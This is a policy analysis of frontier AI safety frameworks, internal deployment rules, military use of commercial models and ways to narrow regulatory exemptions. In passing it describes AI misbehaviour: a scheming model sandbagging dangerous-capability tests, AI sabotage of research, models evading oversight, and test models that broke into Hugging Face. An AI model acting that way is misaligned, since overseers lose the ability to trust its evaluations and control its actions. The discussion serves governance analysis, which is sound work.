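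Anthropic and OpenAI each have two frameworks, one for regulatory compliance and one that is voluntary. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with California's SB 53. Anthropic published this explanation in a new Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice. OpenAI's equivalents are its Frontier Governance Framework and its Preparedness Framework, respectively.

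Version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and is apparently still current, treats internal and public models differently. Under it, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every "publicly deployed" model, but it covers an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model's risks from misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or automated research "significantly exceed" those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, the internal models covered include any that Anthropic uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

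This test for internal models leaves out chemical and biological weapons. If an unreleased model were far better at designing pathogens than any commercially available model, but no better at sabotage or AI research, the policy would not require Anthropic to cover it in a Risk Report until its release.

A changelog note from May 2025 about insider theft suggests a reason. The danger at the level then in question came from many people using an unguarded model, and only a few employees might have been able to steal one. That reasoning fits known weapons, which many people might try to make with a model's help. It is less convincing for the policy's higher threshold, which covers novel weapons, because the feared user there is a single well-funded team that would need only one stolen copy.

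Anthropic can also start using a model internally before reporting on it. The company has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. Employees may have been using the model for some time before that determination. The next Risk Report must also review the decision to use the model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. The latest published version appears to be from April 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development.

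Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which deployments require protection against misuse or misalignment depends on the model's capabilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent analysis, explains that High biological capability requires protection against misuse only for external deployment. High cyber capability also requires protection against misuse for external deployment, and probably requires protection against misalignment when OpenAI deploys the model internally on a large scale. Both capabilities require security controls.

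The risk assessment in OpenAI's legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers models the company has released. It covers internal models only "in some cases", and then only for the risk that they get around human oversight. SB 53's duty also extends to other catastrophic risks from internal use, such as an employee using an internal model to plan a chemical attack.

OpenAI could reply that its framework defines systemic risk to include harm from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", and that its security controls also restrain employees. California could answer that a general definition doesn't help if the assessment process leaves out most internal risks.

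Both companies therefore treat misuse mainly as a danger from outsiders, but misalignment as a danger inside the company too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, makes the same distinction. It calls for sandboxes (isolated test environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against both misuse and misalignment for external deployment.

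Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also extended safety reviews, previously done before public launches, to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for AI research.

| Framework | Internal use covered | When safeguards or reviews are due | AI research threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, voluntary policy | Models with significantly greater misalignment or AI research risk | Analysis within 30 days of that finding | Could replace all its researchers, or AI progress doubles in speed |
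| OpenAI, voluntary framework | Large-scale internal deployment, for some risks | Before deployment at High; during development at Critical | High: like giving every researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| OpenAI, legal framework | "In some cases", for models evading oversight | Before deployment, if risk exceeds acceptable levels | Part of its loss-of-control tiers |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Large-scale internal deployment | Before such deployment, at the AI research thresholds | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

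Pistillo notes that Meta's 2026 framework defines internally deployed models as those "exclusively available to Meta personnel". Under that definition, a model that Meta shared with one outside contractor would no longer count as internally deployed.

xAI's August 2025 framework relied more on numerical tests. For example, a model was fit for deployment if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. That test suits a chatbot. It reveals little about a research agent that only employees use, because the danger there lies more in what the agent does than in which questions it answers.

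### The threshold for automated research

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

In Anthropic's example of doubling, if a normal year brings a ninefold gain from more computing power and better algorithms together, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain, as much as two normal years.

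In July, Anthropic clarified that it would not consider the threshold crossed on the second test if AI tools greatly sped up its research but other sources of progress slowed by the same amount, leaving the overall pace unchanged. This is because the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. But a company in this position would already depend heavily on AI for its research, so sabotage by the AI would be more dangerous. Anthropic's separate threshold for misalignment in high-stakes settings would have to cover that danger.

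Anthropic plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, which it calls "eyes on everything". It also recommends that any developer at this threshold be able to show that even malicious insiders with the fullest access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require rules that bind even the chief executive. However, Anthropic does not commit to following its recommendations for the industry if competitors don't.

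This reservation is the largest change from the company's first policy. Under the original, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The February 2026 version dropped that general promise. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. The company still promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, a condition that may never be met in a close race.

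### Helpful-only models

Anthropic's voluntary policy has no separate rule for helpful-only models. The closest passage recommends that developers that reach the automated research threshold account for "internal tools that are less restricted than product surfaces" and for unauthorised changes to models.

According to METR, the EU's code of practice provides for giving evaluators versions of a model with minimal safeguards where appropriate, if such versions exist and the access is compatible with security. Without such a version, a tester who receives a refusal can't tell whether the model can't do the task or its safeguards blocked the answer.

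When a model refuses a task in a test, it can be unclear whether it could have done it. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Lena, 2026) points out that OpenAI dealt with this in its tests of GPT-6 Astra by counting refusals as successes, which assumes the model could have done those tasks. This method may overstate a model's abilities, but it means the company doesn't have to create an unrestricted copy that somebody could steal.

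Reducing a model's restrictions for a test is legitimate, but a framework that sets safeguards only for the released version offers little guidance on the version being tested. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models in the Hugging Face incident were being tested with reduced restrictions.

### When practice outruns the document

In August 2026, OpenAI warned that its unreleased model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Critical is the top level of the company's Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI had not yet published the safeguards for it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already pointed out this gap in the 2025 version.

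OpenAI then paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and began preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

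On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed Astra's Critical designation, the company's first. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this. Because such a rule would apply during training, long before deployment, it would close much of the gap around internal use. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework by December.

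OpenAI deserves credit for pausing a valuable training run when no document required it to. A company can add safeguards that its framework doesn't mention faster than a legislature can react, but it can also drop them just as fast, and employees or regulators who object would have no written commitment to cite.

### How a voluntary promise becomes binding

California can seek a fine if a large developer doesn't apply a safeguard it published in the framework that SB 53 requires. Anthropic welcomed this because it stops developers from quietly abandoning commitments when models become more capable or competition increases. A developer can still weaken a commitment if it publishes the change and the reasons for it.

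Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the legal framework limits what the state can enforce. If Anthropic breaks a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy, it has probably not breached its legal framework. California could still act if the company made a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, which is a separate violation. A prosecutor might also argue that a company's two documents form a single framework. OpenAI's statement that its two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices" gives that argument some support.

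Companies have a sound reason to keep their voluntary policies separate from the documents the law requires. If a company risks a fine for every missed goal, it will set fewer goals. A separate policy lets it aim higher than the law requires and revise its aims as it learns. Anthropic revised its voluntary policy repeatedly in 2026, issuing five versions between February and July.

The two documents can also cover different harms. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, giving existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. SB 53's numerical threshold is much lower, so a model could pose a catastrophic risk under California law but not under the policy that Anthropic discusses most publicly.

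Even a binding document can contain vague commitments. A company can satisfy much of SB 53's requirement on internal use by promising to monitor "as appropriate". Breaking that promise carries the same fine as breaking a precise one, but the breach is much harder to prove.

Martino Lena makes a similar criticism of the EU's arrangements, under which the AI Office enforces duties whose key terms partly depend on the providers' own criteria. For example, OpenAI released Astra even though monitoring of its reasoning had become less reliable, and treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Martino Lena considers that decision a value judgement that better science alone would not settle. The EU's code requires providers to justify how much risk they accept but leaves them room to decide what counts as an adequate justification.

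### Usage policies and their exceptions for governments

Some companies' usage policies once excluded most military work. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all opened their models to such work, in different ways.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI removes its ban on "military and warfare" uses and keeps a ban on developing or using weapons |
| June 2024 | Anthropic publishes exceptions for selected government agencies |
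| February 2025 | Google drops its 2018 pledge not to pursue weapons or surveillance that violates international norms |
| June 2025 | Anthropic announces Claude Gov; OpenAI launches OpenAI for Government |
| July 2025 | The Pentagon awards Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, matching one it gave OpenAI in June |
| February 2026 | OpenAI agrees to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks |

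OpenAI made its change by deleting words from a policy that applied to all users. A military logistics office could then use its models on the same terms as a haulage company, as long as it didn't use them for weapons. The weapons restriction is hard to apply, because software that schedules ammunition deliveries supports the use of weapons without designing or firing them.

Anthropic's 2024 exceptions to its general restrictions let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or warning of possible military action. The restrictions on weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations remained. The exceptions are a clear example of a context-of-use exemption, since the same request could be acceptable from an intelligence agency but forbidden from a private investigator.

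Google's pledge was part of its AI principles, which governed what the company itself would build. The text that replaced it commits Google to human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but does not list applications Google will not pursue. In late 2025 the Pentagon chose a government version of Gemini as the first model on its new internal AI platform.

Meta's licence terms for its open-weight Llama models ban military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. Meta can do little to enforce either the ban or the limits of the exception, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without Meta's knowledge.

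### Government-only models

A usage policy can permit work that the model still refuses to do. A public model may decline to discuss a document marked secret because it can't distinguish a cleared analyst from someone who stole the document. For government-only models, companies address this by changing the training as well as the customer's terms.

Anthropic built Claude Gov for American national security customers working in classified environments. The company says these models refuse less often when they handle classified material, and are better at intelligence documents, at languages important to national security and at interpreting cybersecurity data. Anthropic said the models had undergone the same safety testing as its other models. OpenAI for Government offered custom models for national security on a limited basis.

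A model can refuse less often on classified material without being helpful-only. Claude Gov can summarise an intercepted message that the public Claude would avoid, while still refusing to design a nerve agent. Outsiders cannot easily establish how much further a government model will go, because only the agencies and the company can test it.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic's voluntary policy covers government-only models. Risk Reports must cover "publicly deployed" models and certain "internally deployed" ones, but the policy defines neither term. A model supplied only to intelligence agencies is not obviously publicly deployed, and it isn't internal to Anthropic. The public model it derives from would be covered, but the changes made for the government might not be.

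Anthropic may voluntarily include such a model in a report. It may also redact material to comply with national security restrictions or third-party contracts, but it must disclose any redactions. The policy makes one senior official responsible for checking major contracts against it, which gives the company a way to notice the gap. California's law is less ambiguous, because making a model available to any third party normally counts as deploying it.

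### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over whether the military could use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic wanted assurances that it would do neither. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use the model for any lawful purpose and refused to accept restrictions from a supplier.

In a public statement on 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a reason for each of the two limits. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, because agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in illegal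 mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement, but that a company could not dictate the terms of military decisions.

The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that his department would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Governments normally use that label for suppliers through which a foreign adversary might spy on or sabotage their systems. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, because the government had relied on two different laws.

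In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

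The two rulings concern different designations, so one doesn't cancel the other, but they are hard to reconcile. Every company that trains and updates a model can influence it, including the competitors the Pentagon continued to buy from. Even if that ability is a security risk, it doesn't explain why the government singled out Anthropic. The government's best answer is that Anthropic had shown it might use its influence to enforce limits the customer rejected.

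On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

### Whether a contract can supply the missing limit

People who side with the government argue that elected officials should decide which lawful uses of AI the military adopts. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can forbid a weapon or cut off its funding, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. They argue that a supplier allowed to forbid surveillance could later forbid support for a particular ally. They also worry that commanders can't safely plan around a system whose maker might withdraw it during a crisis. The June 2026 security memorandum adopted this view.

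The opposing argument is that a supplier doesn't make military policy by refusing to sell a product for one purpose, because the government can still buy from someone else, build its own or ask Congress for new powers. Suppliers may also know better than their customers where a product fails. For example, an engine maker can certify an engine only up to a certain temperature without controlling how the air force operates.

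The engine comparison supports Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons better than its position on surveillance. The objection to autonomous weapons concerns reliability, which is a technical question, and a better model could remove it. The objection to mass surveillance would remain even if the model worked perfectly, because it concerns what a government should be able to do to its citizens. A company may still refuse on moral grounds, as an individual may, but its technical expertise gives it no special authority on that question.

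Neither argument settles whether the government may punish a refusal. Someone could believe that the Pentagon should choose how it uses AI and also that it should only have ended the contract. A supply-chain designation goes further than ending the contract because it can affect the company's business with other contractors.

OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon allowed its models to be used for all lawful purposes, but cited existing rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI said that use of the models would have to meet those standards even if the government later relaxed its laws or policies. If a court or contracting officer reads the agreement that way, the Pentagon could rewrite its weapons directive but would still be bound by the old standards, because it can't change the contract alone. The agreement also kept the models in the cloud, where OpenAI could run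 its own safeguards.

A contract has weaknesses as a substitute for legislation. It covers only one supplier's models, and the public may never see all its terms. People harmed by surveillance are not parties to it and usually can't sue to enforce it. The supplier's main way to enforce it is to stop supplying the model, which the government may treat as a threat to national security.

The supplier also has to detect when a customer breaks its terms, but it may see very little on a classified network. In June, Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike linked to the Pentagon's Maven targeting system.

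## How capabilities move between exempt and regulated contexts

Claude could play a part in a military strike because a family of models that helps programmers and office workers also ran inside the Pentagon's targeting platform. Capabilities can also change context when the weights move to another network, when a company retrains a copy for one customer, or when a model stays where it is but the code it writes goes into another product. These routes differ in cost, visibility and the duties they trigger, so the claim that capabilities change context cheaply may hold for only some of them.

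### The same weights on another network

The clearest documented case is at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would install "o1 or another o-series model" on the laboratory's supercomputer, Venado. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and the weights of o3 in locked metal briefcases. OpenAI had released o3 to the public the month before. Keating (2026) describes the delivery in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, a passage of which appears in van der Weij's *Shortform*.

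Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reports that by late August Venado was running o3 on a classified network for scientists from three weapons laboratories. Their subjects include the ageing of plutonium and safeguards against biological threats. The computer, like the model, was first put to civilian use, and spent its first year on problems such as materials, disease treatment and power grids before the laboratory moved it to the secure network.

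The laboratory mentions no special version of o3 in its announcement, so the weights were probably the ones that ChatGPT's customers used. The deployment changed who could access the model, and it made OpenAI depend on the laboratory to monitor use of the model and to withdraw it, both of which OpenAI can do itself on its own servers.

A model can also be put to military use without leaving its commercial setting. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had disrupted an Iran-linked account that used Claude to compile "targeting handbooks" on American naval forces, according to Prokerala's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026). With Claude's help, the account's users wrote a program that tracked naval positions from public data. They also collected the names of personnel from photo captions and catalogued known flaws in ships' satellite terminals. It's unclear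 whether any Iranian operation relied on the results. No exemption was involved, because this was misuse of a commercial product, but the users needed little more than an account and some prompts.

### Maven and the Iran war

Maven Smart System, a platform made by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence and other data for commanders and speeds up target selection. The Pentagon used Claude through Maven to analyse intelligence data, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC story in Prensa Libre.

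The war with Iran in 2026 increased Maven's use. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and more than 100,000 in September. Another official credited Maven with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

Pentagon officials openly discuss running a commercial model inside a targeting platform, so its use there is well established, but Claude's contribution to any particular strike has not been established. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, reports that Amodei could not say what role Claude had in a strike that killed 120 children. In November, Iran accused the United States of using Maven and Claude in military operations, according to International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026).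 An accusation from one side of a war adds little evidence about individual strikes. The public reports support the claim that Claude sorted and analysed intelligence, which is quite different from choosing a building to bomb. They do not establish whether Maven ran the ordinary Claude or a version adapted for government.

Claude's removal is better documented than its use, and it gives a rough measure of how hard it is to undo a capability's move between contexts. It began with President Trump's order of 27 February, which O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported that day in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*. The Pentagon planned to finish by the end of August but missed that date because Claude was part of several systems, according to BBC reporting relayed by the Korean journalist 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon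 had stopped using Claude.

Maven itself switched much sooner. On 10 September the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" and that the whole transition was about 90 percent complete. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Maven's users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said they liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude, but he was not a neutral judge, because his department was fighting Anthropic in court.

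The Pentagon replaced one company's model with another's inside a targeting system in a few months, which is good evidence that the capability does not depend on a particular supplier. The slower removal elsewhere suggests that most of the work is in connecting a model to the systems around it, not in obtaining the model.

### Variants for government networks

A company can also retrain a copy of its model for one kind of customer, as Anthropic did with its Claude Gov models. Agencies were already using these models on classified networks when Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) announced them. By September 2026, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, also offered government-tuned versions of commercial models.

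The copy that moves by this route has different weights from the public model, so a safety report on the public model may no longer describe the copy accurately. Anthropic said Claude Gov went through the same safety tests as the public models, but the results could differ, because a model trained to refuse less with classified material should behave differently on at least some of those tests.

No company appears to have published the cost of such a variant. Fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the computing power of the original training, so the technical cost is probably low for a company that already has the model. Cleared staff, secure computers and government approval may well cost more than the fine-tuning.

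### From security agencies to police

For AI models, this route is largely a hypothesis. In Verfassungsblog, Vogiatzoglou argues that intelligence services work increasingly closely with police and private bodies, which blurs the institutional line between them. This explains how a tool could pass from one to the other, but it doesn't document a transfer. No public case appears to show a European intelligence service handing an AI system to the police since the AI Act took effect.

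The nearest precedent is Palantir's Gotham platform, an older kind of software. American intelligence agencies were among its first customers, and police in the German state of Hesse began using a version called Hessendata in 2017. In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the state law authorising such data analysis was unconstitutional because it set too few limits. The case shows that a product can move from intelligence agencies to police and that courts can intervene afterwards. However, this product moved because Palantir sold it to a second market. The harder case, in which an agency secretly lends its own copy, remains undocumented.

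In the United States, Maven may be moving from military use toward police work. According to Harper, the Pentagon is extending it to every command and to the National Guard Bureau. The Guard is a military force, but state governors can call it out for floods and riots. A unit that used Maven to follow a crowd would be using a military tool to do something close to police work. There is no report that any unit has done so.

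### From an internal tool to the next model

With AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's coding agent, the weights stay put and the output moves. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a loop:

1. A fast Gemini model proposes many programs for a problem, and a more powerful one contributes fewer but deeper suggestions.
2. Automated tests run and score each program.
3. The programs and scores go into a database.
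4. An evolutionary algorithm selects programs from the database to put in the next prompts, and the models try to improve on them.

AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication, an operation central to Gemini's training, into smaller pieces. This made the code for that operation 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. Another program it wrote, which schedules jobs in Google's data centres, recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources. That program had been in use for more than a year when Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025.

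This is clear evidence that an internal system helped train the models it is built on, but weaker evidence that a capability moved between contexts. The faster code makes the next Gemini slightly cheaper to train but does not give it AlphaEvolve's skill at finding algorithms. The 1 percent saving is small, but it is worth a good deal of money when training is so expensive, and engineers can repeat the process elsewhere in the code. Google DeepMind says that optimising code of this kind now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

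A model's output can pass on more of the model's traits when it is used to train another model. In 2022, Anthropic researchers described a method called constitutional AI, in which one model picks the better of two answers and its choices help train a second model. If an internal model had a hidden fault, this kind of training would be more likely to pass it on than a matrix multiplication that engineers can read and test.

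Companies say that this kind of work is growing. Kwon and Casper cite Amodei's statements that AI wrote roughly 90 percent of Anthropic's internal code and that Claude had a "very active role in designing the next Claude". According to Anthropic documentation quoted by Pistillo, staff used several unfinished versions of Opus 4.6 during late-stage training, and this use grew over time. Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also seem to have been used internally before release. These are the companies' own accounts, and a company that sells coding models has a reason to stress how much it uses them. Still, the accounts agree, and nobody seems to dispute the general picture.

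AlphaEvolve has since moved a second time, from internal tool to commercial product. By May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described it as a core part of Google's infrastructure, and one of its circuit designs had gone into Google's next generation of AI chips. Other companies could also use it through Google Cloud, which cites the internal savings in its marketing. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, so AlphaEvolve now speeds up AI development outside Google as well.

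Safeguards can also move from internal tools to public models. Google DeepMind lists safety mitigations for frontier models among the things AlphaEvolve has helped develop, so a rule that slowed all such transfers would slow those mitigations too.

### Weights that anyone can download

Anyone can use published model weights in any context. In the best-known military case, Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some from the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had built a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Meta's Llama. They adapted the model with about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a small amount for a language model. Meta said the use was unauthorised.

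ChatBIT is better evidence that adapting a model takes few resources than that the result is dangerous. The underlying model was small and already old, and there was no public evidence that the army had deployed the tool. Llama's release also shows why this route has no natural point at which to impose a duty. Meta had duties as the publisher, but later users only had a copy of the model file.

The research exemption has a similar weakness, because a company can use a dataset collected by a non-profit in a commercial product without anyone transferring a model.

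### One model in five contexts

Suppose a large Californian developer, whose staff all work in the state, finishes training a model in early 2027 using more than 10^26 operations. It plans to sell the model in the EU eventually, so it should already have notified the Commission that the model would pass the lower European threshold. The example also involves a university team that wants to find out how dangerous the model is, and an American defence agency.

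| Crossing in 2027 | What moves | Duty that begins or ends | Who is told, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: the developer's staff start using it | Nothing; staff get access | California's duty to assess risk from internal use begins | The state, in a confidential summary, normally within three months |
| February: a university team borrows a helpful-only version | Access to a less restricted copy | None, if the team mainly evaluates the model | No duty to tell anyone |
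| March: a US defence agency receives an adapted version | A retrained copy, to a classified network | California's transparency report falls due; lawful federal use drops out of the risk assessment | The public, by the time of delivery, with security redactions |
| May: a member state's border force receives a system for checking visa applications | Answers from the developer's servers | EU duties for the model as a marketed product begin; high-risk duties for the system come later | The AI Office, through a model report due by delivery; the public, through a summary of the training data |
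| June: the public gets a chatbot | Answers, through a website | EU disclosure duty for chatbots begins; California requires a new report if the version is substantially modified | Users, when they start a conversation; federal officials up to 30 days before release, if the company agrees |

The second row depends on how California's law defines "deploy". The definition excludes access that a company gives a third party mainly to develop or evaluate the model. This is reasonable because a developer that had to publish a full report before outsiders could test a model would probably let fewer of them try. But it means that sharing the least restricted copy in the example, which is also the first to leave the company, triggers no new reporting duty. If the team kept the copy and began using it to design drugs, the exception should stop applying, but the state would have to rely on the developer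 to notice the change.

The defence contract is the first of these crossings that requires the company to publish anything, although many people would expect it to be the most secret. The report might contain little about the adapted version once the company had removed the sensitive parts, but it would at least show that a new frontier model existed.

For the border force, the delivery date matters more than the exemption. Because the force is a public authority and receives its system before the high-risk duties start, those duties don't apply to the system until August 2030 unless its design changes significantly. The EU's duties for the underlying model, however, begin with this one contract, before any member of the public has used the model.

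As a result, the release in June adds little in Europe. If the company had released the model to the public in January, it would have had to publish its Californian report and send its European documentation before any of the other crossings. The model would have reached the same five groups of users, but regulators would have known about it months earlier.

Capabilities can also move between contexts in a way the table doesn't show. Between January and June, the developer's staff might use the model to write training code and grade answers for its successor. California's next summary might mention the risk of relying on the model in this way, but no separate duty covers the code or the grades. In Europe, the first record of this help would probably be the successor's model report.

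### What slows a crossing down

Classification mainly slows movement from exempt to regulated contexts. Los Alamos could bring in o3 in a briefcase, but a copy later trained on secret documents would be hard to bring out, because a language model can sometimes repeat passages from its training data. Training such a copy is also difficult. Harper quotes James Mazol, the deputy to the Pentagon's research chief, as saying that the department can't use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. The department has asked Congress to fund government-owned data centres that contractors would run. If Congress agrees, one of the main practical limits on military variants will weaken.

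Secrecy is less effective at containing know-how. An engineer who learns on a classified project that a training method works can't disclose the project's secrets, but might remember the method.

Separate infrastructure also limits what a model can do once it is installed. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, that official could not connect the model to other software, build agents or give it access to an inbox. The comparison is an anecdote from an anonymous user, and it doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the network. But it fits the slow removal of Claude from the Pentagon's other systems, where the connections around the model were also the hard part.

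This qualifies the third premise of the loophole argument, that a capability can move easily to another context. Copying weights or opening an account takes little effort, but giving a model the data, tools and permissions that made it useful in its old setting can take months. The move is probably easier when the new user wants only answers, as with the Iran-linked account, and harder when the model has to act inside an existing system.

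Contracts make it legally riskier to move a model between contexts, but not technically harder. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons gave it grounds to refuse the Pentagon's terms, and Claude was eventually removed from the Pentagon's systems. But the Pentagon kept the capability because OpenAI and xAI sold similar models. A supplier's contract can therefore keep its own model out of a context, but it can keep the capability out only if competitors insist on the same terms or have nothing as good. Contract terms did even less to restrain ChatBIT's developers, who did not need Meta's cooperation once they had the model file.

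### Which direction is best documented

The evidence is strongest for movement from commercial products into military and intelligence work. Los Alamos, Maven, Claude Gov and ChatBIT are separate, dated cases with named organisations, and in most of them the supplier or the customer confirmed the transfer. According to other work cited by Vogiatzoglou, useful AI usually starts with commercial providers and then moves into military systems.

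The movement of capabilities from internal tools to public models is also well documented, though almost entirely by the companies themselves. The 1 percent figure for AlphaEvolve, from 2025, is one of the few published measurements of how much an internal system sped up the training of its successors. Claims about how actively Claude helps design the next Claude are harder to check, because outsiders can't see how the work would have gone without Claude.

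The evidence is weakest for movement from intelligence services to police, the crossing that most worries critics of the AI Act's national security exclusion. This gap matters because movement from regulated to exempt uses has different legal consequences. When a commercial model enters defence work, legal duties may no longer apply, but the developer has usually tested and documented the original for its civilian customers. A tool that starts in an intelligence service may reach the police with no such record. Secrecy probably explains part of the imbalance in the evidence, since companies like to announce defence contracts and intelligence services have little reason to disclose that they have lent a tool to detectives.

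## Ways to narrow the exemptions and what each costs

Legislators can narrow an exemption without deleting it in at least five ways. The table compares them by the failures they address: harm inside the exempt context, use of exempt systems outside that context, and relabelling of systems to qualify for the exemption. An intelligence tool that reaches the police without test records, for example, needs a different remedy from a coding agent that its developer calls research.

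| Design | Harm inside | Leakage | Relabelling | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability duties before any use | Partly | Yes | Yes | Testing models that would never have hurt anyone |
| Duties that begin at the crossing | No | Yes, if someone reports it | Little | Records for tools that mostly stay where they are |
| Defined thresholds for internal use | Partly | Partly | Yes | Arbitrary limits that need frequent revision |
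| Parallel rules with cleared inspectors | Yes | Partly | Little | Scarce experts, and more people who know secrets |
| Expiring waivers, counted in public | Little | No | Yes | Paperwork, and some information for adversaries |

### Duties before any use

Regulators could base a company's duties on what its model can do, so that relabelling the use wouldn't remove them. Executive Order 14110's reporting duty worked this way, though it only required companies to report information. A stricter rule would make a developer test a model for dangerous capabilities, and add safeguards to match the results, before its own staff, a university or an army could use it.

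*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies voluntarily adopt a policy of running tests of this kind before internal use. They would test first for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. A scheming model could do badly on purpose in a test of weapons knowledge, so a developer that hasn't ruled out scheming can't fully trust the results of other tests.

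The most useful precedent for narrowing the exemptions is the American regime for dangerous pathogens. Nobody may possess Ebola virus for any purpose without registering with the Department of Health and Human Services, and applicants have to submit plans for security, biosafety and incident response. The rule covers federal agencies as well as companies and universities, so in at least one field the government's own laboratories have to register like everyone else's.

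Officials can list dangerous organisms by name, but developers find out what a new model can do mainly by running it. OpenAI was running this kind of test when its models broke into Hugging Face. A rule on use would therefore have to allow testing and set separate requirements for containing it.

Kwon and Casper compare language models with medicines. Drug companies must give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing, well before any sale. But a drug candidate is a fixed substance that doctors give to volunteers for a particular illness, whereas a language model has no single use, its developer may change it every day, and the people it harms may never have agreed to take part.

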